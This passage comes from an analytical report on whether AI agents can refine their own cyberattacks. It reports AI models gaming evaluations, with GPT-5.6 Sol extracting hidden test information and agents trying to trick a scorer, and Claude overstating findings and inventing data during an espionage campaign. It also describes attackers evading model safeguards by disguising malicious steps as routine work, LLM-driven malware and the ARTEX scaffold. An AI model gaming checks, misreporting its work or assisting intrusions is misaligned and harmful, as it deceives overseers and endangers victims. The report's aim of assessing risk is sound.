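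The model then groups similar lessons and discards any proposed improvement supported by fewer than a fifth of the tasks in the batch. SelfOp adds new text if the guide doesn't cover a lesson, but only strengthens the existing wording if the guide covers it and the agent ignored it.

These precautions seem to matter a lot. When Ullah and colleagues ran an early version without them, it made changes that only one of 12 failed tasks supported. When two proposed changes contradicted each other, it adopted both 78% of the time. The guide grew from 122 to 2,612 words over 14 rounds.

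The full method produced these success rates on 80 tasks that it had not used for training:

| Model doing the tasks | Original instructions | Guide by GPT-5.4-mini | Guide by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 62% | 67.5% |

The smaller model using its own guide outperformed the larger one using the original instructions. Each model's guide also worked for the other. These results are the clearest evidence here for the third premise, because the lessons improved results on new tasks and didn't depend on the model that had learned them. An attacker could also give a finished guide to a thousand agents with almost no extra effort.

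The improvement levelled off quickly, however. SelfOp's stopping rule, which tracks how many of the proposed lessons are new, selected the guide from the eighth of 14 rounds. Later rounds mostly repeated advice already in the guide. With the best guide from any round, the agent solved only one more of the 80 test tasks than it did with the selected guide.

The lessons added to the guide were mostly general procedure, such as what counts as proof that an input works. Fixing many of the remaining failures probably requires knowledge of a particular program or more skill than the model has, and general advice can't provide either. The limit may therefore come from the guide and the model using it, and a different kind of improvement might still get past it.

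Ullah and colleagues found that the method's results depended on its settings. With batches of 32 tasks, the smaller model scored 35%, slightly below its score with the original instructions, because the remaining lessons were too general. They had also set the stopping rule using ten earlier runs on similar data, so the rule might end the process at the wrong time on different data.

With only 80 test tasks, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The gains of 17 and 18.5 points are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain. The team did not test any other kind of security task.

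During training, SelfOp could also consult the patch and the crash report for each vulnerability. Without them, the score still rose from 36% to 45%, but this was a smaller gain. An attacker could get these for many old vulnerabilities, since software projects often publish them, but not for a flaw that nobody has reported.

The process was fairly cheap. Testing the guide on 80 tasks after every round cost $1,400, or about $1.25 per attempt. At that price, the 128 training attempts in the first eight rounds would cost about $160, not counting the analysis of the results.

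### Malware that asks a model to rewrite it

The experiments so far all ran in a laboratory. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a real program that was meant to change itself. Google's researchers found the program, which they call PROMPTFLUX, in early June 2025. It requests new code from Google's own model, Gemini, that antivirus software won't recognise. One version prompts Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour and to keep the rewriting function in each new copy.

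Google Threat Intelligence Group judged this malware to be experimental, although it resembles the machine in the claim. Its developer had switched off the function that would update the program and had limited how often it could contact Gemini. The samples showed no ability to compromise a victim's device or network. Google also disabled the accounts and other assets behind it, a risk for any malware that relies on somebody else's model.

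Even with the function switched on, PROMPTFLUX would lack most of the loop. Google's account describes no step in which the program tests whether a new version escapes detection or learns from versions that failed. Without these steps, hourly rewriting would improve the program only by luck, and a faulty rewrite could stop it from working at all. The changes can still help an attacker, because some antivirus software looks for exact pieces of known code.

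Malware already in use relied on models for simpler work. The same 2025 report describes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL queried an open-weight model for commands to collect documents and system information, but it did not revise itself.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's follow-up, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), describes a related program called HONESTCUE. The program requests code from Gemini for its next stage, not for a new version of itself. That stage downloads and runs another piece of malware. Google's researchers saw small changes from one sample to the next and a single account uploading the samples to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. They suspected that one person or a small group was testing whether antivirus software would catch the samples.

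If they were right, HONESTCUE had a working loop of attempts, checks and revisions, but a person ran it. Automating that loop looks much easier than inventing it, since the scanner already does the checking. The February report found no breakthrough in capability among state-backed groups, though it covers only what Google could observe up to then.

### What changed in each case

Most of the cases here involved changes to the scaffold, which includes an agent's instructions and notes, rather than to a single attack program, the model's weights or the research that produces new models.

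| Case | What changed | Use beyond the original target |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, prompt refinement | Scaffold (instructions for one task) | None |
| Wei and colleagues, workflow refinement | Scaffold | Other tasks from the same competition |
| Wei and colleagues, self-training | Weights | Other tasks from the same competition |
| CyberEvolver | Scaffold, separately for each target | Not tested |
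| SelfOp | Scaffold (written guide) | New CyberGym tasks and a second model |
| PROMPTFLUX | A single attack program, by design | None shown |
| HONESTCUE | A single attack program, apparently revised by hand | None shown |

The table omits increases in the number or length of attempts because these change none of the four. No case changed the research that produces new models.

The third premise therefore holds for a limited number of rounds. CyberEvolver's agents kept improving against a single target throughout the experiment, and SelfOp's guide improved results on new tasks for about eight rounds. Neither experiment shows gains that stay the same size or grow from round to round.

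One likely reason is that the model reading the failures stayed the same throughout. It can only record lessons it can recognise, and it finds fewer new ones as the guide fills up. SelfOp's results fit this explanation, since GPT-5.4-mini scored 10 points higher with the guide GPT-5.4 wrote than with its own. Self-training is the only method here that changes the model between rounds, and nobody in these experiments ran it for a second round.

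## Which results a machine can check for itself

An agent that refines its own attacks gets better at whatever its check rewards. If the check rewards crashes, the agent will get better at causing crashes, even if most of them are useless to an attacker. The third premise therefore depends on how well a machine can check for the results an attacker wants.

A *strong verifier* is almost always right, works quickly, and needs no human help. A *weak verifier* is often wrong, works slowly, or measures something that only resembles the goal.

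### Goals with a clear answer

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits self-improvement unusually well because strong verifiers are common in it. If an attacker breaks a cipher, the message becomes readable. A forged signature passes the ordinary signature check, and a successful break-in gives the attacker rights or records they didn't have before. They even claim that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". That is nearly true of the capture-the-flag tasks in their experiments, where the agent either submits the hidden string or doesn't.

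A clear goal can also be enough for AI agents to work with little human direction outside the laboratory. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) for 29 November describes a campaign that Amazon's threat researchers link to China. The operator gave a group of agents a list of addresses and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a server, which an agent can check by running one. The agents failed against university servers for nearly a full day, then found and exploited a zero-day in a medical imaging program. They needed little human direction, but the goal didn't require them to stay hidden or find anything valuable.

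### How CyberGym checks an attempt

CyberGym (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind SelfOp's results, is a good example of a strong verifier. It contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent has to reproduce each flaw from its description by finding an input that triggers it. Human experts need about five hours to do this from a public report, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

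The check relies on a *sanitizer*, a tool that adds tests around risky operations when a programmer compiles the code. A program that writes outside its own area of memory may otherwise carry on as if nothing had happened. The sanitizer stops it at once and produces an error report. CyberGym runs the agent's input on two versions of the program, one from before the patch and one from after it. The attempt succeeds if

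1. the sanitizer stops the old version, and
2. the sanitizer doesn't stop the patched version.

The first condition shows that the input causes a memory error. The second makes it likely that the error is the one in the description, since the patch removed it. An input that crashes both versions has either triggered a different error or exposed an incomplete patch. Wang and colleagues examined such inputs and found at least 17 incomplete patches and ten zero-days that the agents had triggered by accident.

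The benchmark still depends on some weaker checks. The team used a language model to remove tasks with vague descriptions or with patches that fixed several problems. People reviewed 300 of the results and found this filter 96% precise, so a few poor tasks probably remain.

An attacker looking for a zero-day has no patched version to compare against, so they can check only the first condition. That can be enough to start with. Wang and colleagues let agents search 431 projects without any description of a flaw and found another 25 zero-days.

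CyberGym covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. Such errors account for more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. But a sanitizer wouldn't flag a web form that returns other customers' records, because the program doesn't crash and the error lies in who receives the data. To catch it automatically, a verifier would need a rule about which customer may see which record.

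Turning a memory error into control of the program also needs a separate check, such as whether the attacker's own code ran.

### Rare successes and false alarms

A fairly accurate check can mislead an agent badly if real successes are rare. Suppose the check accepts every genuine success but also accepts a share *f* of the failures. If an attempt really succeeds with probability *p*, the share of accepted attempts that are genuine is

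*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *f* = 1%, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt really succeeds | Share of accepted attempts that are genuine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

Making more attempts doesn't change these shares. On the hardest tasks, an agent that stops at the first accepted result will usually stop at a false one. If it then trains on the accepted attempts, it will mostly learn from failures. A check that works well on easy tasks may therefore be too weak for hard ones.

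ARTEMIS made such an error when it mistook a return to the login page for a successful login. One remedy is to repeat the result independently. Help Net Security describes Xalgorix, an open-source testing tool in which a second agent must exploit each vulnerability again before the tool reports it as real. If the second agent can neither confirm a finding nor rule it out, the tool passes it to a person. If two checks each accept 1% of failures and their errors are independent, only 0.01% of failures pass both. But two agents built on the same model may misread the same page in the same way, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

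### Reliability across machines

An exploit that works on one machine may fail on another. In November 2026, the security firm Calif published details of a serious flaw in Java, a platform that runs a lot of business software. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that only servers with certain recent Intel or AMD processors are vulnerable, and that a server may be safe when idle but vulnerable when busy. Calif also warned that each target needs its own preparation.

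An attacker testing on older machines would have concluded that the exploit never works, but on new, busy machines it might have looked completely reliable. Each result would have been correct for the machines tested.

The number of test machines matters too, because an exploit with a 3% chance of failing on each machine will still succeed on all 100 of 100 machines about 5% of the time. A perfect score on 100 machines therefore can't rule out a 3% failure rate, and it is evidence about the real targets only if the test machines are a fair sample of them. A machine can check reliability automatically, but someone has to know which systems the test machines should copy.

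### Staying undetected

A successful exploit produces a visible result, but an intruder trying to stay hidden can't confirm success from the lack of a response, because defenders who notice an intruder may wait a while to see what the intruder is after.

Suppose the defenders have a 30% chance of noticing an intrusion in its first week, and that half of those who notice wait before reacting. If the week passes quietly, the chance that nobody has noticed is

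0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5) ≈ 82%

The quiet week raised the attacker's confidence only from 70% to 82%. An agent that counts every quiet week as a success would learn from some weeks when the defenders were watching it.

The uncertainty can last for months. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a zero-day in VMware's server management software for more than two months before a fix came out, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) for 22 November. During that time, the group could not be certain whether any victim had noticed.

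Attackers can run their software through a scanner before using it, as the developer of HONESTCUE apparently did with VirusTotal. The scan quickly shows whether the products in the scanner detect the software, but not whether the target's own monitoring or staff would. Uploading to a shared service also exposes the software to defenders, and the uploads let Google's researchers follow the changes from one sample to the next.

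GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at finding flaws, but hardly better at Irregular's tasks on evading detection. The lack of a good check for evasion may help explain the difference, but Irregular's results don't test this explanation, and the evasion tasks may just have been hard.

### Value and delayed effects

A thief can check whether stolen money arrived or a ransom was paid, but a spy who copies 10,000 documents has no immediate way to check whether they are valuable. Their value depends on who wants them and what those people already know, and the documents may be out of date, already public or planted by the defenders. A language model can rank them by apparent importance, but the ranking is only an estimate, and the people who asked for the information may need weeks to judge it.

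Some goals also take weeks to check because the effect comes late. If an attacker wants access that lasts six weeks, each round of improvement on live targets takes six weeks, so at most eight rounds fit in a year. Running more intrusions at once gives more evidence per round but doesn't make the rounds shorter. When access finally fails, the agent also has to work out which of its earlier actions caused the failure, if any did. Ullah and colleagues describe the rewards available in security tasks as "often sparse, delayed, or non-computable". That description fits these goals much better than the claim that the checks are perfect.

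### What a copy of the target can answer

A private copy is useful for questions about how software behaves, because the same software in the same state usually behaves the same way. It is much less useful for questions about people, parts of the network the attacker hasn't seen, or future changes.

| Goal | What the attacker can learn from a copy | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | Whether it works on this version and set-up | Whether the real target matches the copy |
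| Reliability | How often it works on the set-ups in the test | How common those set-ups are among real targets |
| Staying undetected | Whether the security products in the copy react | Other monitoring, and what the staff notice |
| Valuable information | Almost nothing | What the files contain and who would want them |
| Access that lasts | Whether it survives a restart or a planned update | Whether the owner replaces the machine or investigates |

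An attacker can speed up part of the last test by moving the copy's clock forward, but doing so won't reveal whether an administrator will replace the server next month.

### Claimed successes in an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

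Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The attackers' system could check exploits reliably, because a successful exploit made the target send back a signal that a model couldn't produce just by claiming success. Login details are also simple to test, so better software around the model could probably have caught many of the false claims about them. Claims about important discoveries are harder to check, because someone has to know what is already public and what the group's employers want.

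Anthropic's examples also show how long people spent checking Claude's work. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the person spent five to 20 minutes on review. At those ratios, one reviewer could keep up with roughly 18 to 30 agents. That number would fall quickly if the reviewer had to repeat the agents' work to verify the results.

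Anthropic gives no error rate and can see only how its own models are used, so it's hard to tell how much the false claims slowed the group. Models have also improved a lot since then. A year later, the agents in the medical imaging case needed little human direction, although their goal was much easier to check than the value of stolen documents.

### Gaming the score

Claude's mistakes in the espionage campaign may have been honest, in that nothing rewarded it for them. A different problem arises when an agent finds a way to get a good score without doing the task.

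METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, ran into this in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

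| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these figures robust. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The choice of scoring rule made the highest estimate about 24 times the lowest. If a horizon doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for its cyber tasks, it would take about 21 months to grow that much.

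METR and Redwood Research found that the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident had spent days trying to trick the scorer of their evaluation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Cheating is less of a problem for an attacker when passing the check is itself the goal. An agent that gets into a company's server by an unexpected route has still got in, and extracting a hidden file might be what its operator wanted. On practice targets, the check only stands in for the goal, so an agent that learns to exploit mistakes in the set-up can keep raising its scores without getting better at attacking real targets.

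### When people have to check

Software maintainers already have to deal with machine-made results that only people can judge. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, thinks it may have 30 billion installations.

Curl began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019 and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the programme. Somewhat more than 15% of reports were real in earlier years, but the rate fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted flaws invented by language models. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a typical fake, which cited a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. Running the program would have immediately shown that the report was false.

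The invented reports then largely disappeared. By April, the share of reports confirmed had recovered to 15% or 16%, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. But there were about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all written with AI. In a later post, *The pressure*, he wrote that more than one arrived each day and that he spent almost all his time on them.

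Good reports can take longer to deal with than bad ones. A maintainer has to understand the problem, decide whether it affects security and find out when it arose. Stenberg estimates in his slides that this takes hours to days per report. Fixing the problem is usually quicker.

The hardest question is often whether a real bug is also a vulnerability. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model examined 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026). Three others were limits that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

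A larger batch came on 5 November, when Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one message. Each came with a way to reproduce the problem. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the reports, 91% described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. The second figure is low partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. If each report took four hours to assess, the batch would have taken one person 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks.

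Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the misjudged reports arise when AI models put together strange sequences of options until something unexpected happens, although no real application would ever use curl that way. This is expected from a search that rewards any misbehaviour, because the check confirms that the program did something wrong but contains no information about how people use it.

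To get more help assessing its heavy load of reports, curl began handling those of low and medium severity in public on 26 October. Stenberg accepted that this gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users have the fix. More than 50 public reports had arrived by mid-November, according to *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. He also writes there that Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl, so maintainers can't safely ignore machine-made reports. The following week, curl received eight new reports and confirmed none as a vulnerability, according to *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*.

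Large companies also have trouble keeping up. A survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery, reported in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) for 15 November, found that nearly half of security teams in organisations with at least 5,000 employees close or postpone findings they lack time to check fully. ProjectDiscovery has a commercial interest in the subject, but the result is consistent with curl's experience.

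Attackers can sort through findings more easily than maintainers, who have to consider every report because one of them may be serious. An attacker can try to turn all 45 findings into exploits and keep only those that give access to a realistic target. That test is automatic, and it removes most of the harmless bugs that curl's maintainers spent so much time on.

### What no general analyser can decide

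No program can examine every other program and correctly report whether it has a flaw, though maintainers and attackers would both like one that could. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any question about what a program computes, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. By *Rice's theorem*, no analyser can answer such a question correctly for every program.

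A similar argument works for harmful behaviour. Suppose a perfect analyser could determine whether any program will ever delete a user's files. We could then take any program *P* and build a new program that runs *P* in a sealed simulation, where it can't touch the files, and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files if and only if *P* stops, so the analyser's result would show whether *P* stops. Since this would work for any *P*, it would solve Turing's problem. That is impossible, so the perfect analyser can't exist.

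Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1984) similarly shows that no virus detector can be right about every program. It defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. For any detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. The detector is wrong in either case.

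These theorems still allow many useful tools. An analyser can be right about most programs, decline to answer in difficult cases, or raise some false alarms in order to miss nothing. Programmers can also write software so that they can prove particular properties of it, as they do with formally verified software. The theorems concern machines with unlimited memory, and a real computer has only a finite number of states. But one kilobyte of memory already has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so checking them all isn't practical.

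The theorems also don't prevent anyone from confirming that a particular exploit works. The attacker runs it on a copy of the target and sees whether it has the intended effect. One successful run shows that the program has a flaw, but even many failed attacks can leave open the possibility that another would work.

Patches are harder to check than exploits because an exploit needs only one input that works, while a patch has to stop every input that would trigger the flaw. Tests can show that a patch stops the known attack, but usually not that it stops all the others. Each of CyberGym's incomplete patches had passed as a finished repair until an agent happened to find an input that still caused a crash. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to the whole process of finding a flaw, proving that it exists and patching it, with 920 vulnerabilities from 139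 projects.

This difference helps attackers find a way in but works against them when they try to hide. To be sure of staying hidden, an attacker would have to know that no detector on the target will ever react, while the defender needs only one that does. Cohen's result doesn't support Wittkotter's "digital ghost" either. It shows that every detector makes mistakes about some program, but that doesn't mean any single program escapes every detector. Once defenders have a copy of attack software that doesn't change, they can add it to a list and recognise it wherever they can look for it.

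## Access to models, practice systems and live targets

An attacker who wants AI to improve intrusion software needs a capable model, realistic systems to practise on and access to the real target. Other people can restrict all three. Developers decide who may use their best models, owners keep details of their systems private, and defenders can end an attack once they notice it.

### Closed models and their safeguards

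A *closed model* runs only on computers that its developer controls or approves, so the developer can check each request and refuse it. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs automatic classifiers that look for abuse, and searches for misuse afterwards. It applies stricter refusals and broader monitoring to accounts that it considers higher-risk. When OpenAI announced these measures, it planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

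Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker, so a developer also needs to watch what an account does over time. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, 8.5% of requests got through. If each attempt had that chance independently, ten attempts would produce at least one answer 59% of the time. Closing the account after three attempts would reduce that to 23%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to treat similar requests alike, and one answer is much less than a complete attack.

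The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 got past Claude's safeguards by disguising each part of the attack as routine technical work, so the model never had the full malicious context. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), Anthropic has since banned the accounts and added defences to flag such attacks, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded. Criminals have also got past the safeguards. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several operations that relied on Anthropic's commercial coding agent in campaigns lasting weeks.

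### How far open-weight models lag behind

An attacker can avoid these controls by downloading an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor private copies, ban their users or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse. AISI met few refusals when it tested recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but accepted them after a few repeat attempts.

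AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
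| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The headline figure is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI considers its range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. A model may also stall on a range because it can't plan a long job rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

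CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, though the comparison covers much more than hacking.

Open-weight models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI's run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition won't help at a step the model has no chance of completing.

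If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. Counting from AISI's tests in November, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. These dates could easily be wrong. AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. However, MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports that AISI thought open models could soon have cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos and a cyber version of GPT-5.5.

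Keeping a model closed therefore seems to delay attackers by months, which gives defenders time to use the better model first. But an attacker who has the weights can also train the model on successful attacks, as Wei and colleagues did.

### ARTEX, a tool without a model

ARTEX shows that an attacker doesn't always need the best model. A Chinese security engineer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 as a free penetration testing tool. It is a scaffold with no model of its own. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, an operator connects it to an outside model, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi, and gives it a target and a goal. ARTEX divides the goal into tasks for specialised agents, which run existing security tools and use the results to decide what to do next.

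On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals and other attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and companies in many other sectors. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI's finding that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were cheap and reasonably capable, and the FBI saw no sign that they resisted requests presented as penetration testing.

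The FBI also said that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công*, from the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, traces this figure to Microsoft data. *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*, from IBTimes Australia, points out that it was the fastest time, not an average. The figure therefore can't show how much faster a typical intrusion has become.

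The campaigns reached many targets but failed against most of them. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives figures for two espionage campaigns:

| Campaign | Targets | Known to be compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least 9 |
| Customers of the software company ConnectWise | More than 2,250 Microsoft 365 environments | At least 162 |

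The known successes come to roughly 4% and 7% of the targets. The 2,250 environments are those the hackers tried to access, as IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains, though some accounts treat them as breached.

The number of stolen items can also overstate their value. In another campaign, according to Shivam, ARTEX agents took more than 300 certificates for signing iPhone apps, but only three passed the validation checks of the researchers who investigated.

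Attackers have several ways to get the models that ARTEX needs. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal keys for paid AI services, then using those keys to search for more. A developer can cancel a stolen key, but that won't stop an operation that keeps finding new ones. A man suspected of attacking South Korean banks probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller or another go-between, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*.

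The engineer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. But a scaffold, like a model, is very hard to withdraw once published. People had already made copies and altered versions, which are still circulating along with a commercial edition.

### Speed, scale and new techniques

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) distinguish *capability uplift*, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from *throughput uplift*, which makes attacks faster or more numerous. The Google DeepMind team studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges, of which the model solved 11. They concluded that AI at the time mainly gave attackers speed and scale. The model they tested was much weaker than those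 of late 2026, so this conclusion needs checking against newer cases.

CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reports that in early 2026 a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices protect the edges of company networks. Moses thinks the attacker was probably one person or a small group, working on a scale that used to need a larger and more skilled team (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

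But the attacker's skill did not grow to match. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit vulnerabilities in the devices themselves, according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, and the attacker left well-defended networks for easier ones. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the attacker struggled to write new exploits or fix failed attempts.

The Korean bank attacks look similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* describes breaches of a service that lets brokers check on loan applications and a system that supports employees working on their phones. At least nine banks reported attacks or were named as targets in local reports, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. But the attacker's files don't show how much of the work the agents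 did alone, as Clubic's *Il utilisait l'IA pour pirater des banques* notes.

The attackers in the espionage case that Anthropic reported in 2025 used mostly public tools. In a later analysis, Anthropic found that they used about as many techniques as groups it rates as medium-risk. The case was unusual because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack together.

There is also evidence for new techniques. Agents found the zero-day in the medical imaging program, and the Zero Energy runs included what AISI called original research. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, says sophisticated attackers have built pipelines for producing zero-days, while others get poor results they can't improve. Some attackers still do the hardest part themselves. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one who used a DeepSeek agent to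 look for targets and start attacks, but whose confirmed successes came from manual exploitation.

The confirmed intrusions mostly show gains in speed and scale, with a few new techniques. This pattern may partly reflect which attackers get caught. Both the FortiGate attacker and the Korean suspect left their files on servers that anyone could access. A more careful group with better methods would be less likely to appear in the public record.

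A technique can also be new to an attacker but already known to experts. A novice who uses one to break into a bank has gained an ability, even though experts learn nothing from the attack. Wittkotter's claim requires techniques that are new to experts too, because a tool that only spreads existing expertise would stop improving once it had spread all of it.

### Which targets an attacker can copy

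Attackers can practise most easily on software that anyone can buy or download. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra built a series of exploits that escaped a well-protected browser's sandbox, a barrier that Irregular had switched off in its own test. The model also combined several vulnerabilities in a protected operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. An attacker with a similar model could do the same work in private and use the exploits against anyone running the same versions of the software.

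Attackers can also set up their own copies of some defences, because the makers sell them. *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026) describes an attacker who used commercial AI to repeatedly test ways of evading security software before using them. A person still directed the work. Like HONESTCUE's virus scans, such tests can't cover a company's own monitoring.

A service that runs only on its owner's computers is much harder to copy. A bank doesn't sell the program that tells brokers about their loans, so an outsider can study it only by sending requests to the live system and reading the responses. An attacker might build an imitation from those responses, but it would leave out anything the service never revealed.

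Industrial systems are hard to replicate partly because of the cost. An attacker may be able to buy the same controller a factory uses, but would also need its settings, the machines it controls and some idea of how the physical process behaves. Booz Allen's laboratory contained hundreds of devices and still represented only a generic factory. A government could afford a good replica of one important plant, but a criminal group that wants to attack fifty different plants probably couldn't afford to replicate them all.

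An organisation's people and habits are the hardest part to reproduce. An attacker may know that a company has a night administrator without knowing that she always checks unexpected logins by phone. A language model can play her in a simulation, but it will only behave as the attacker expects her to.

Attackers can use information stolen in one attack to improve their practice copy of a target's network for the next. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, found victims' system configurations and AI-written attack plans among the FortiGate attacker's files. But attackers usually have to interact with the live network to collect such information, which risks discovery.

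An attack that works every time on a practice copy can still fail on the real target if the copy is inaccurate. Suppose the attack needs six details of the target to be right, and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The copy then matches the target in all six with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the attack's first use on the real target has about a 47% chance of failing. More practice on the same copy wouldn't reduce that chance, but learning more about the target might.

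### Attempts on a live target

On a live system, the chance of detection limits how much an attacker can gain by trying again.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with a chance of 0.05 and leads to detection with a chance of 0.10, and that either event ends the attack. By the earlier formula for live networks, the chance of ever succeeding is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3

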